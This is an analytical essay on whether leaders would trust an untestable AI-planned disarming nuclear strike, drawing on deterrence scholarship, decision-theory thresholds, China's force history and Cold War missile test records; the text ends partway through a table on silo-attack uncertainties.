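# Would leaders trust a disarming nuclear strike that was planned by AI and could not be tested?

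## What the strike would require, and why nobody could rehearse it

A disarming strike is a first strike meant to leave a rival unable to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Strategists have discussed the idea since the early Cold War, sometimes calling it a "splendid first strike", but no government has attempted one against a nuclear-armed rival. The usual explanation is second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. A first strike against a state with this capability would be close to suicidal, so even a far richer and better-armed country has limited power to coerce it.

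Governments protect their ability to retaliate by hiding, hardening, moving and duplicating their weapons. The United States spreads its weapons across silo-based missiles, submarines and bombers. Russia and China also move missiles around on large trucks, while Britain relies on submarines alone. Some writers now think that artificial intelligence could help an attacker defeat all these protections at once. An AI system might also plan the attack and estimate its chances of success. A government would then have to decide how much to trust a forecast about an operation that no one has ever carried out.

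A more modest aim is damage limitation, which means attacking a rival's nuclear forces to reduce the retaliation without expecting to prevent all of it. In a March 2026 interview with the non-profit 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy, who studies AI and national security at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said most academic specialists think that destroying 90% of Russian or Chinese weapons would achieve little, since the remaining 10% would still devastate the United States. American policy has long tended to favor damage limitation, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. An estimate that an attack would destroy nearly every weapon supports damage limitation, but it also implies that a disarming strike would fail.

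The target includes both the weapons and the systems that warn leaders, carry their orders and direct nuclear forces, known as nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). A state that can neither receive warnings nor send orders may be unable to use its surviving weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), the American NC3 system comprises, by some estimates, 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Its warnings come from two independent kinds of sensor, such as radar and infrared satellites.

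### What must succeed together

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, lists six things that an attacker must manage simultaneously. One is political, overcoming the taboo against using nuclear weapons at all. The other five are military:

- Find and destroy every missile submarine at sea. The search area runs to tens of millions of square miles, seawater blocks radar, and a single boat may carry as many as 200 warheads.
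- Find and destroy every mobile launcher. Crews park them in tunnels, under bridges and beneath netting, and move them at night or under cloud.
- Destroy every silo. The attacker knows where they are, but each needs an almost direct hit, and silo missiles are the quickest to launch.
- Disrupt the rival's NC3, or arrive too fast for it to react. Many nuclear states can launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report incoming missiles and before anything lands. Land-based missiles take about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China.
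- Intercept whatever survives. Decoys cost less than interceptors, and Winter-Levy puts the price of a system that might stop North Korea's missiles, though not Russia's, at around $3.5 trillion over 20 years.

These tasks depend on one another. A cyberattack that delays the rival's orders gives the attacker more time to hunt launchers. If the attack on submarines begins ten minutes before the attack on silos, the rival has ten minutes to launch its silo-based missiles. Pimpale points out that a stronger missile defence allows a less thorough first strike, but this helps only a little when one missed submarine can launch more warheads than the defence can stop.

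### The missing rehearsal

Armed forces regularly test parts of such a plan. Missile crews fire at empty ocean, and hackers attack practice networks. A full rehearsal would have to include the other side's submarines on patrol, its launchers in their hiding places and its officers at their screens, with none of its personnel aware that it was an exercise.

Rehearsing the plan against the adversary's actual forces could start the war, even if the attacker stopped short of the final blow. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy argues that an attacker cannot try its malware on the actual networks because the intrusion might look like the opening of a disarming strike. Russia's published doctrine supports his argument. The Russian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024) lists conditions that permit Russia to use nuclear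 weapons. They include reliable data on a ballistic missile launch against its territory, a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones that then cross its border, and any action against critical infrastructure whose loss would disrupt a nuclear response. A trial realistic enough to be useful could meet all of these conditions. The same policy treats even large exercises near Russia's borders as a military risk. The Congressional Research Service reports that American officials likewise believe an attack on US NC3 would be highly escalatory.

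Governments announce ordinary missile tests in advance to reduce alarm. China notified other countries before it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024, according to the State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025). An attacker could also announce a trial of its disarming strike, but the trial would then not show how the rival behaves when surprised, which is among the things the attacker most needs to learn.

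Planners could still simulate the strike by attacking a virtual or even a physical copy of the rival's networks. But the copy would contain only what they already know about those networks, which are among the most closely guarded systems any state owns. If an AI system used the same intelligence to draw up the plan and build the copy, any error in that intelligence would be in both, and a strike that worked in the simulation could fail against the real networks.

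### Three different assurances

Whether the strike will work depends on where the targets are, whether the weapons and cyber operations will perform, and how the rival will react. The evidence for each is different, and an AI system could be trustworthy on one but not another.

The case for AI is strongest in finding targets. American satellites, aircraft and listening posts probably collect more than human analysts can review, and machine learning is good at tasks like picking out a launcher in a mass of images. Narrowing the search area would also reduce the number of warheads needed, since most unclassified models of such an attack assume that the attacker bombards the whole area where a launcher might be. A government could check individual locations by sending another sensor to look, but this would not reveal launchers the system had missed, because nobody would know where to point the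 second sensor. The locations would also go out of date as the launchers moved.

The rival, meanwhile, is trying to mislead the system with cheap countermeasures such as netting over roads, dummy launchers and recordings of a submarine played through underwater loudspeakers. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House director for technology and national security who gave the interview with Winter-Levy, says that to be certain of every location, a state must also be certain that it has seen through every countermeasure. AI may also help the side that hides. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes an argument by Edward Geist, a scholar at the research organization RAND, that AI may serve as a "fog of war machine" and so preserve deterrence.

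Weapon performance is the easiest of the three to support with ordinary test records, at least for missiles and warheads. Malware has no such record against its real target, and the rival can fix the vulnerability it relies on in a routine update without knowing that anyone meant to use it. Missile defence falls between the two because interceptors can fly against practice targets, but the software that separates warheads from decoys needs data about the rival's decoys. Winter-Levy notes that rivals could stage their own missile tests to corrupt that data.

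Predicting the rival's reaction mostly means predicting what people will do. British submarine commanders carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may contain an order to retaliate, to open if they conclude that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation automatically if it detected signs that the national command had been destroyed. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that no rule requires an American president to launch on warning of incoming missiles, so two presidents could make opposite decisions after the same warning.

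The rival may also start reacting long before the strike. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, doubt that even artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, could easily neutralize an arsenal. They expect that a state fearing this would give more people launch authority or install its own dead-hand systems. An attacker's AI would then have to predict procedures that the rival had changed in secret, perhaps in response to that AI. Even China's present posture is in dispute. According to Arms Control Today's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*, the Pentagon says China is making progress towards a counterstrike on early warning, while the Chinese government confirms only that it is improving its early warning and rapid response.

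### Would a president believe it?

Lalwani and Winter-Levy wrote about these obstacles in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Lalwani imagined telling the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with 100% certainty. She doubts that he would accept the claim without question. Even if he did, she doubts that he would feel certain enough to attack, because nobody can test the capability in advance. Winter-Levy adds that the attack would mean launching hundreds, possibly thousands, of nuclear weapons based on a belief. He also expects political and institutional delays to outlast any sudden technical breakthrough.

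This is informed judgement, not evidence of how presidents behave. The figure of 100% also makes distrust more likely, since it is easy to doubt a machine presented as infallible. A better system would report a lower figure, and it is unclear how much lower a leader would tolerate. Lalwani and Winter-Levy also do not rule out moments of real advantage. Winter-Levy recalls that from the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean, though it was never good enough for a disarming strike. An AI system that only improved the analysis of existing intelligence might create another such advantage, and the rival might not notice in time to adapt.

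Pimpale thinks the window could be much wider. In his view, meeting the requirements is physically possible but has been too expensive, and that expense has protected deterrence. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender runs out of money first. If the interceptor costs only $100,000, the defender has the advantage. He argues that by the mid-2030s AI-assisted research could make military hardware about ten times cheaper for the leading country. That country could then afford dense constellations of radar and laser satellites to expose submarines, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, while its rival would still pay the old prices for countermeasures.

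*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion with less technical detail. It suggests that AI might produce a "transparent ocean" in which submarines cannot hide, pinpoint mobile launchers, or yield a missile defence that removes a rival's ability to strike back. Any of these could help give one state what the paper calls a "strategic monopoly" on power. The paper presents them as possibilities, without estimating their cost or reliability. It also lists Geist's fog-of-war machine, which would obscure the attacker's view of its targets if a rival had it.

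Neither work examines whether a leader would trust an untested plan. Pimpale treats willingness to strike as a moral problem. He argues that accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, and estimates that deaths might then fall from millions to tens of thousands, a toll that governments have accepted in other wars. That addresses a leader's objection to the killing, but not the suspicion that the map of targets is wrong. In his account of the arms race, the attacker keeps building until it is certain of success, but he does not explain where the certainty would come from. Hendrycks and colleagues do write about leaders tempted to act, but those leaders fear a rival's coming AI breakthrough and are deciding whether to sabotage its AI project or attack its data centres, not its nuclear forces.

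Pimpale's remarks on bargaining contain a stronger reply. A state that seemed able to disarm its rivals would have enormous leverage without firing anything. Uncertainty partly helps the attacker here, because a rival that doubts the strike would succeed may still fear that the attacker's president believes it would. An AI forecast too weak to justify a strike might therefore still frighten a rival government, and Lalwani's doubts about the president would offer that government limited comfort.

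### Who would decide

In the United States, the president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons. The National Security Council put this authority into writing in 1948, and the Defense Department reaffirmed it in 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons*. The president may ask military leaders for advice but does not need their agreement, and neither they nor Congress can overrule the order, according to the Congressional Research Service. Officers may question whether an order complies with the laws of war, but the Congressional Research Service expects such questions to lead to consultation and changes to the order more often than to refusal. Apart from the laws of war, nothing in American law forbids using nuclear weapons first.

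A president weighing a disarming strike would have time to ask for alternatives and question whoever brought the forecast, unless the chance seemed about to vanish. The often-described limit of less than ten minutes applies to a president whose country is under attack. The Pentagon's 2022 nuclear review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions, but an official who read the AI system's estimate and passed it on would seem to satisfy that wording, even if the official could do little to check it.

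Russian policy also gives the decision to the president. The Federation of American Scientists' *What do Putin's constitutional changes mean for Russian nuclear launch authority?* says that the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff are widely believed to have their own command briefcases. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* describes a system meant to prevent any one person from issuing the launch command, though it is unclear whether all three must take part. A Russian president might therefore need at least one other person to agree, which an American president does not.

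China's arrangements are the least known. A disarming first strike would break its declared policy of never using nuclear weapons first. Its government says only that command is highly centralized under the Central Military Commission, the body that runs the armed forces. A 2004 Chinese military text, translated by the Union of Concerned Scientists, leaves open whether the commission or its chair alone can order a launch. The difference may now be slight. According to MP-IDSA's *Xi Jinping, the Chinese Military and the Struggle for Power*, the fall of two senior generals left the commission with only Xi Jinping, its chair, and Zhang Shengmin, a political commissar with no experience of military operations.

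## Theory: how sure a leader would have to be

Whoever has the authority to launch would have to compare the strike with waiting. Decision theory gives a simple way to do this. Let V be the gain if the strike disarms the rival, D the loss if it fails and the rival retaliates, and I the cost of acting, which the attacker pays whether or not the strike works. Let p be the probability of success, and let waiting count as zero. On average, striking is then worth pV − (1 − p)D − I. This is at least zero only if

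p ≥ (D + I) / (V + D)

The right-hand side is the required confidence, the lowest probability of success at which striking looks better than waiting. Tan (2026), a finance researcher, asks in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* how large the prize must be to justify striking at a given probability of success, and gets V = (I + (1 − p)D) / p. Solving for p gives the formula above.

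Suppose a leader thinks losing the country's cities would be 99 times as bad as disarming the rival would be good. Then V = 1 and D = 99. If acting itself has no downside, the required confidence is 99/100, or 99%. This leader should refuse a strike with a 98% chance of success.

These values are invented, and with I at zero, only the ratio of loss to gain matters. A leader who thought the loss was nine times as large as the gain would need to be 90% sure of success, and one who thought it was 999 times as large would need to be 99.9% sure.

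The harm to the attacker from acting (I), which comes even if the strike succeeds, could include the anger of allies and, for a leader who cares about them, the deaths of people in the rival's country. This harm can rule out the strike altogether. If I equals the value of success (V), the leader would have to be certain of success, and if I is greater than V, no probability of success is high enough. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy points to the years when only the United States had nuclear weapons. American leaders had two objections to a preemptive attack on the Soviet Union that did not depend on the odds of success: they thought the public would not tolerate it, and they did not want to look like the aggressor.

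### When waiting is dangerous

The calculation so far assumes that waiting is safe. If the rival may attack first, waiting carries a probability w of the same loss D, so it is worth −wD. The required confidence then falls to ((1 − w)D + I) / (V + D), which is 89.1% if w is 10% and the other values are unchanged. V must now exclude the benefit of escaping a rival's attack, because the formula already counts it through w.

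A 10% chance of a nuclear exchange is high. *U.S.-China Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Hu, Kamel and Story, 2026) reports an expert forecast of 1.3% for an exchange between the United States and China by 2030, rising to 3.4% in scenarios where the United States deploys nuclear weapons in the region. These figures would lower the required confidence only to 97.7% and 95.6%, and even that overstates the effect, since an exchange could be much smaller than the retaliation after a failed disarming strike. At the forecast's baseline rate, the cumulative risk would take three or four decades to reach 10%. A leader who thinks that far ahead might accept correspondingly lower confidence, but those decades would also leave time to reduce the danger without a war.

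In a crisis the estimate could jump. A leader who saw a 50% chance that the rival was about to launch would need only a 49.5% chance that the strike would succeed. The attacker's own preparations could also give its leader reason to fear a launch. Glaser and Fetter (2016), who examined whether the United States should keep trying to limit damage from a Chinese attack, argue that the ability to do so gives both sides reasons to act quickly in a crisis. A rival that expects to lose its weapons may want to use them early. An attacker who understands this will estimate a higher w, so an AI system that made the strike more likely to succeed could also lower the success probability the attacker requires.

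The confidence a leader needs depends on the size of the loss and the danger of waiting. In this table, V is 1 and I is 0.

| Loss D | Waiting is safe | 1.3% danger | 10% danger | 50% danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 90.0% | 88.8% | 81.0% | 45.0% |
| 99 | 99.0% | 97.7% | 89.1% | 49.5% |
| 999 | 99.9% | 98.6% | 89.9% | 50.0% |

Waiting can look dangerous even when the rival is not about to launch. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that AI development could undermine mutual assured destruction, in which both sides have a second-strike capability, and it treats preventive war as a further risk. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a "strategic monopoly" that would leave rivals subject to the winner's will and might sustain an "unshakable totalitarian regime". A leader who expected the other side to gain such a monopoly first might regard that as a loss comparable to D. Winter-Levy doubts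 that leaders would weigh the two equally. He says they know what nuclear war looks like, but nobody knows how bad life would be after another state had won the race to AGI.

A closing opportunity only removes a reason to wait. If the chance to strike will last, waiting has some value because planners can use the time to check their intelligence. Suppose a year's work would reveal for certain whether the plan was sound. If the opportunity would definitely survive the year, the leader should wait, however high p is, since waiting offers the same chance of success without the risk of failure. If it had only an even chance of surviving, the required confidence would be about 99.5%. If it would vanish tomorrow, the figure would be 99%, as in the first example. For the figure to fall below 99%, the leader must also believe that waiting will leave the country worse off than it is now.

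Tan contrasts a nuclear standoff with the race to AGI. In Tan's model of the race, a misaligned system, whose goals conflict with human welfare, ruins both sides regardless of who built it. The loss reduces the payoffs for going first and going second equally, so it cancels out and gives neither side a reason to wait, however large it is. In a nuclear standoff, a larger D does discourage a first strike, provided that waiting is reasonably safe. If a leader thinks devastation is as likely after waiting as after striking, D cancels out here too, and the strike is worthwhile whenever pV exceeds I.

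### If the AI's picture is wrong

An AI system's stated confidence is a probability calculated from a picture of the world: how many launchers the rival has, how its submarines behave, what its officers will do. Model error is the possibility that this picture is itself wrong. Let r be the chance that the picture is sound, p the AI's stated confidence, and q the chance that the strike would succeed anyway if the picture is wrong. The overall chance of success is

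r·p + (1 − r)·q

Suppose the AI reports a 99% chance of success, the leader thinks there is a 90% chance that the AI's picture is sound, and a strike based on a wrong picture would have a 20% chance of working. The overall chance of success is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 91.1%. Even if two leaders agreed completely about the AI system, the one who sees a 10% danger in waiting would accept the strike, because that leader needs only 89.1%, while the one who thinks waiting is safe needs 99% and would refuse.

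A higher estimate from the AI would hardly change this. If the AI reported 100% instead of 99%, the overall chance would rise from 91.1% to 92%. Raising r from 90% to 95% instead would bring the overall chance to about 95%. The calm leader, who is still harder to satisfy, would have to be 98.9% sure that the AI's picture was sound even if it reported 99.9%.

The 20% for q may also be too high. A disarming strike is vulnerable to common-cause failure, in which one mistaken assumption makes many parts of the plan fail together. If the rival has a decoy that fools the AI's image recognition, the attacker may miss every launcher the decoy protects, and extra warheads aimed at the wrong places will not help. With q at zero, the overall chance in the example is exactly 89.1%, and the fearful leader has no reason to prefer striking to waiting.

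An AI system could allow for its own possible errors before reporting a figure, but the leader would still have to judge whether it had allowed enough. The value of r therefore has to come at least partly from outside the forecast, from tests of the plan's components and from evidence of how closely the system's past probabilities have matched outcomes.

### How much doubt deters

The defender can use the same calculation in reverse. To deter an attacker who needs 99% confidence, the defender must create slightly more than 1% doubt, or more than 10.9% if the attacker needs only 89.1% confidence. Strategists call this doubt first-strike uncertainty. Wu Riqiang of Renmin University of China defines it in *Certainty of Uncertainty* (2013) as the probability that the attacker will suffer nuclear retaliation. Wu asks "how uncertain is enough?" instead of the Cold War question "how much is enough?"

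One answer is that almost any doubt would be enough to deter a leader from striking. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, argued in a 1983 essay in The New York Review of Books that an attacker with thermonuclear weapons needs "a kill rate very near 100 per cent". A lower rate might be enough to deter the other side, but it would not make the attacker safe.

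Bundy was describing the share of weapons destroyed, which differs from the probability of destroying them all. Suppose the rival has 100 weapons and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average one weapon survives, and the chance that none does is about 37%. For a 99% chance of destroying all 100, the attacker would need about a 99.99% chance against each. An official who told a president that an AI system had given the plan "99%" would have to explain whether this was the expected share of weapons destroyed or the chance of destroying them all.

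Bundy also developed the idea of existential deterrence. He thought nuclear war would remain overwhelmingly unattractive to both sides as long as each had forces that could survive an attack, so that no leader could suppose a complete disarming strike possible. The historian Marc Trachtenberg went further and argued that the mere existence of nuclear forces makes states more cautious, because any armed conflict might escalate. Denis Healey, a former British defence secretary, wrote that a 5% credibility of American retaliation was enough to deter the Russians, though reassuring the Europeans took 95%. Healey was writing about whether Washington would choose to retaliate, but the same calculation applies to whether its weapons would survive. If waiting is safe and retaliation is the only drawback of attacking, his rule implies that Soviet leaders thought the loss at least 19 times as bad as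 the gain was good. A 5% doubt would deter the calm leader in the earlier example, but not the fearful one.

The political scientist Devin Hagerty introduced the term first-strike uncertainty in a study of the 1990 crisis between India and Pakistan. In his view, to deter an attack, a state only has to plant a "seed of doubt" in the attacker's leaders about whether they can destroy all its weapons before it retaliates. Avery Goldstein, also a political scientist, applied similar reasoning to China. He thought its small arsenal could deter much stronger rivals by leaving them unsure.

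Albert Wohlstetter, a leading Cold War strategist, had already criticized a version of this view in RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*. A journalist had claimed that ten American hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand warheads. Wohlstetter replied that the example sounded plausible because it assumed the ten bombs were certain to reach their targets. If a surprise attack would probably destroy the bombers on the ground, the threat of retaliation is much weaker.

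Wu takes a position between these views. He agrees with Goldstein that doubt can deter, but finds him too optimistic because a very small doubt may not be enough. He also thinks Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, two American scholars who argued in 2006 that the United States could disarm China, ignored every uncertainty and assumed that American intelligence was perfect. Blair and Chen (2006), in *The Fallacy of Nuclear Primacy*, also disputed the claim that a surprise American attack could destroy all of Russia's or China's retaliatory forces.

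### What was enough in China's case

Wu traces the history of China's nuclear forces alongside what Chinese, Soviet and American leaders believed about them. He looks for the moment when each government began to think that China could retaliate. China's arsenal at that moment indicates how much doubt that government considered enough, though Wu does not try to calculate an exact threshold.

China is a useful case because for decades it lacked what Wu calls assured retaliation, the ability to strike back after an attack that came without warning. He describes four ways to achieve it: having very many weapons, keeping quiet submarines at sea, launching silo-based missiles on warning, or keeping mobile missiles constantly on the move. When he wrote, China had about 240 warheads and noisy submarines. It kept most warheads apart from their missiles, and its mobile launchers usually stayed in garrison.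 It relied instead on hiding its weapons and moving them in a crisis.

Hiding mobile missiles can be very effective. During the 1991 Gulf War, American and allied forces carried out 1,460 strikes against Iraq's Scud missiles, but there is no evidence that they destroyed a single mobile launcher. Wu warns against applying this directly to China, because American intelligence watches Chinese missiles far more closely in peacetime than it watched Iraq's.

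His example of too little doubt is the Sino-Soviet border conflict of 1969. China had two H-6 bombers and a few DF-2 missiles, which could not be kept fueled. Soviet leaders seriously considered a nuclear attack, and a former Soviet intelligence officer later recalled that they did not fear China's nuclear potential. Premier Zhou Enlai told his Soviet counterpart that China would resist "to the end", but did not mention nuclear retaliation. American officials also had a low opinion of the Chinese force. In 1971 Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, told a meeting that the United States had some disarming capability against China but none against the Soviet Union.

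Wu attributes Soviet restraint to China's plan for a "people's war". A Soviet marshal reportedly said that a large nuclear attack on China would mean world war, while a limited one would lead to endless guerrilla fighting. Moscow would have faced these consequences even if it had destroyed every Chinese nuclear weapon. In the formula, these consequences made I too high, whatever the value of D. But the evidence is fairly thin. The marshal's remark comes from the memoir of a Soviet defector, Arkady Shevchenko. *Issues in Sino-US Nuclear Relations* makes the same argument, but it also cites that memoir, along with an interview with a former Soviet intelligence officer.

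The change came with the DF-3, a mobile missile that China began to deploy in 1971. By the middle of the decade China had only about 25, and each needed a convoy of service trucks and at least four hours of preparation before launch. Yet a 1974 American intelligence estimate credited China with "a modest but credible nuclear retaliatory capability" against the Soviet Union. Wu concludes that the threshold was "surprisingly low". China needed only a few mobile missiles that could reach the adversary's territory or bases, and some effort to hide them.

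Chinese leaders took about ten years longer to gain the same confidence. In the mid-1970s most of their missile units could not launch without technical help from the defence industry. The missile force held its first independent launch exercise in 1977 and did not go on combat duty until 1984. Wu attributes the gap to the caution of foreign intelligence services. They could see that a missile was in the field but could rarely tell whether its crew could fire it, so they assumed that it worked.

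A mistake by its adversaries helped protect China in the 1970s. If an AI system could tell from intercepted messages and training patterns which units were unable to launch, an attacker would no longer have to assume the worst, and the same force might not create enough doubt to deter a strike. Wu argues that below the threshold the stronger side will be strongly tempted to strike.

Wu's history shows more about what governments believed than about what would have stopped them from attacking. He does not identify a Soviet or American leader who considered attacking after 1974 and decided against it because of the DF-3. The American estimate was about retaliation against the Soviet Union, and the DF-3's range of 2,650 kilometres was far too short to reach the continental United States. For the Soviet view, Wu relies on a professor at a Russian military academy, who wrote in 1994 that China's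 nuclear force had become substantial only in 1974.

In *Living with Uncertainty*, Wu (2020) used a simplified model of a nuclear exchange to test China's ability to retaliate against the Soviet Union in 1984 and against the United States in 2000 and 2010. In each case retaliation was far from assured. He infers that China's standard for effective deterrence is very low, which follows if Chinese leaders knew how vulnerable their forces were and accepted it. But this doesn't show how much doubt would deter an attacker, because many things besides doubt could explain why nobody attacked. The Belfer Center's *Merits of Uncertainty*, an announcement of a seminar by Wu, attributes China's posture to its faith in the nuclear taboo and to leaders who put political control of the weapons ahead of the weapons' survival.

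Wu was fairly confident that China could maintain this position. According to a summary of his 2019 talk (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2019), the United States was highly unlikely to be able to push China's deterrent below its 2010 level, given China's economic and technical capacity. That judgement assumes China has time to respond, which a sudden advance in AI might not allow. Missile defence also makes China less sure it could retaliate, just as hidden missiles make the United States less sure it could disarm China. Wu thinks neither government knows where the threshold lies when both kinds of doubt are present.

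### Two cities or twenty

The formula so far allows only complete success or complete failure. The case for damage limitation assumes that a strike can partly fail, so the formula must also let the size of the loss vary.

Suppose, as before, that losing twenty cities counts as a loss of 99, and that losing two counts as a tenth of that, 9.9. If the leader is sure that even a failed strike would leave the rival able to hit only two cities, the required confidence drops from 99% to 90.8%. Someone who believes in mutual assured destruction would reject the assumption that losing two cities is only a tenth as bad as losing twenty. If losing two is nearly as bad and counts as a loss of, say, 80, the leader still needs to be 98.8% confident.

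Under the lower estimate, the required confidence can fall to zero if a leader fears an attack. A leader who sees a 10% chance of losing twenty cities by waiting values waiting at −9.9, exactly the same as losing two cities for certain. Any chance of complete success, however small, would then make striking look better than waiting. Damage limitation therefore makes most sense to someone who already thinks that a nuclear war is likely. Glaser and Fetter define its purpose in similar terms, as a meaningfully better outcome in an all-out war.

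But the leader would have to trust the AI's estimate of the worst case as well as its estimate of success. In the earlier example, the AI system reports a 99% chance of success, and there is a 90% chance that its picture is sound. If the picture is sound, the leader would lose two cities if the strike failed. If it is wrong, the strike has a 20% chance of working, and the leader would lose twenty cities if it failed. The expected value of striking is about −7.1, and nearly all the expected loss comes from the 10% chance that the picture is wrong. The calm leader should refuse, even though the AI predicted that losses from a failed strike would be limited. The fearful leader, who values waiting at −9.9, should still strike.

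Governments have never had a firm basis for deciding how much damage is too much. In the early 1960s the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, defined "assured destruction" as the ability to kill 20 to 25% of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. According to Glaser and Fetter, this standard mostly reflected the point at which extra warheads would add little damage, and was not based on evidence about how much loss Soviet leaders would tolerate. McNamara's analysts, who left out damage from fire, estimated that assured destruction would take 200 one-megaton warheads. By later calculations that included fire, 70 could kill a fifth of the Soviet population and 40 a fifth of the American population.

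The high standard did little harm at the time because the United States could not reduce Soviet retaliation even to that level, but it makes a large difference against a smaller arsenal. In 2016 Glaser and Fetter counted about 45 Chinese missiles able to reach American cities. By McNamara's standard, the United States only had to cut China's retaliation roughly in half to claim it had meaningfully limited the damage, and Glaser and Fetter thought it was well able to do so. The remaining retaliation might still have killed tens of millions of Americans. A standard that allowed less damage would have been much harder to meet.

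Glaser and Fetter accept that fewer deaths would be better but still recommend that the United States stop seeking this capability against China. They think its benefits are small because the United States and its allies can deter China with conventional forces. The drawbacks include a more hostile relationship, pressure on China to use nuclear weapons early, and a greater risk of accidental launch. In the terms used here, preparing to limit damage may reduce D while raising w. Winter-Levy thinks the level of acceptable damage is a political question that depends on the stakes and the leader and is very hard to settle in advance.

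### Where the calculation breaks down

People do not necessarily decide by comparing averages, but the formula has problems even as advice, because it needs a number for D. A leader may find it absurd to say that losing a country's cities is 99 times as bad as anything, or may regard the loss as infinite. If waiting is perfectly safe, the required confidence approaches 100% as D grows, so treating the loss as infinite seems to justify refusing every strike. If waiting carries a danger w of the same infinite loss, the required confidence approaches 1 − w, which is 90% for a 10% danger. The leader is then choosing the option less likely to end in catastrophe. Bundy's near-100% standard therefore depends less on the horror of nuclear war than on the belief that war is very unlikely if nobody starts it.

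The probabilities are even harder to estimate, because nobody has a record of past disarming strikes from which to calculate r or q. One successful strike would not show whether the odds had been 90% or 99%. Forecasts of nuclear war, like the one Hu and colleagues report, depend on expert judgement about an event with almost no precedents.

Economists distinguish risk, where the odds are known, from Knightian uncertainty, where they are not. A leader who doesn't know the odds might work with ranges. If r could be anywhere from 70% to 99%, the AI's 99% becomes an overall chance of between 75.3% and 98.2%. The leader who needs 99% can refuse, because even the top of that range is too low. The leader who needs 89.1% has to know whether r is high enough, which the AI's forecast cannot establish.

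Tan notes that standard expected-value calculations break down under deep uncertainty about catastrophic outcomes, and cites economic research that recommends strong precaution in such cases. For a nuclear strike, precaution would usually mean waiting, but a frightened government could describe the strike itself as the precaution. Suppose the leader judges each option by its worst plausible case. With r at 70%, striking is worth about −23.7. If the danger of waiting could be as high as 20%, waiting is worth −19.8 at worst, so the leader waits. If it could be as high as 30%, that value falls to −29.7, so the leader strikes. The decision therefore depends on how bad a case counts as plausible, and in a crisis the advisers with the most frightening intelligence would have the most influence over that judgment.

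A government can also decline to make the calculation. A Chinese leader who kept to the country's no-first-use policy would not need to estimate r. But the policy would be under the most pressure in a crisis, when waiting seemed dangerous and an AI system predicted that the strike would work.

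## Engineering evidence: what can be tested short of the strike itself

Peacetime tests give planners evidence about r, the chance that the picture behind an AI system's forecast is sound, but they provide much more evidence about some parts of a disarming strike than about others.

### Missiles against silos

Silo-based missiles have the fullest test record. *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack* (Bunn and Tsipis, 1983) describes the American procedure of the time. The Air Force picked a missile at random from the deployed force and brought it to alert in its own silo. A missile that did not come to alert counted as a failure. If the missile passed, technicians took it to Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, replaced its warheads with measuring equipment, and gave it to a randomly chosen crew to fire at Kwajalein, an atoll in the Pacific. A new type of missile typically had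 25 to 30 test flights early in its deployment and five to ten a year after that.

Moving a missile to a test range for launch can hide faults in its operational silo. In 1964 Robert McNamara approved Project Long Life, in which crews would launch modified Minuteman missiles, carrying very little fuel, from operational silos. The first had enough propellant to burn for seven seconds, and its launch in South Dakota showed that a Minuteman could be launched from an operational site, according to Kirtland Air Force Base's *First Minuteman I launch*. Later attempts in North Dakota with the newer Minuteman II failed, but a similar short-range missile then launched successfully from the test range at Vandenberg.

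Official reports can also hide faults. A 1980 article in The New York Review of Books describes a January 1967 Pentagon meeting, based on the memoir of Ernest Fitzgerald, an Air Force official who was there. The general in charge of Minuteman II admitted that about 40% of the new missiles were out of action, mostly because their guidance systems had failed. When he took over the program the previous summer, his briefers had told him it had no problems. An AI system that worked from the briefers' figures would also have missed the problems.

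The attacker knows less about what happens when the warheads arrive. The United States and the Soviet Union held their last atmospheric tests in the early 1960s, when the hardest targets of interest were about a tenth as strong as the silos of 1983. They therefore had few measurements of the pressures needed to crush such a silo. No government had ever exposed a silo to a nuclear explosion. American engineers estimated the strength of their own silos from theory and scale models. Soviet planners had even less to go on because they could not examine the concrete doors. Planners of the 2025 American strike on Iran's buried plant at Fordow faced a similar problem with conventional bombs.

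No one had tested fratricide either, in which one warhead's explosion destroys or deflects others arriving nearby. A second warhead arriving within seconds of the first meets a fireball and winds strong enough to hold up a two-ton boulder. If it arrives ten minutes later, it still has to cross a dust cloud at about six kilometres per second, and the surviving missiles may already have been launched.

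Bunn and Tsipis estimated how these doubts would affect a Soviet attack on the 1,000 American Minuteman silos, with two warheads aimed at each silo. The table shows the share of silos destroyed, and each row adds a difficulty to the one above. Bias is the distance between the target and the average point where the warheads land.

| Assumption | No bias | About 90 m | About 185 m | About 280 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
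| Every missile works | 86% | 84% | 76% | 63% |
| 75% of missiles work | 72% | 70% | 62% | 50% |
| Light fratricide | 65% | 62% | 56% | 45% |
| Other estimates also prove too optimistic | 45% | 43% | 38% | 31% |

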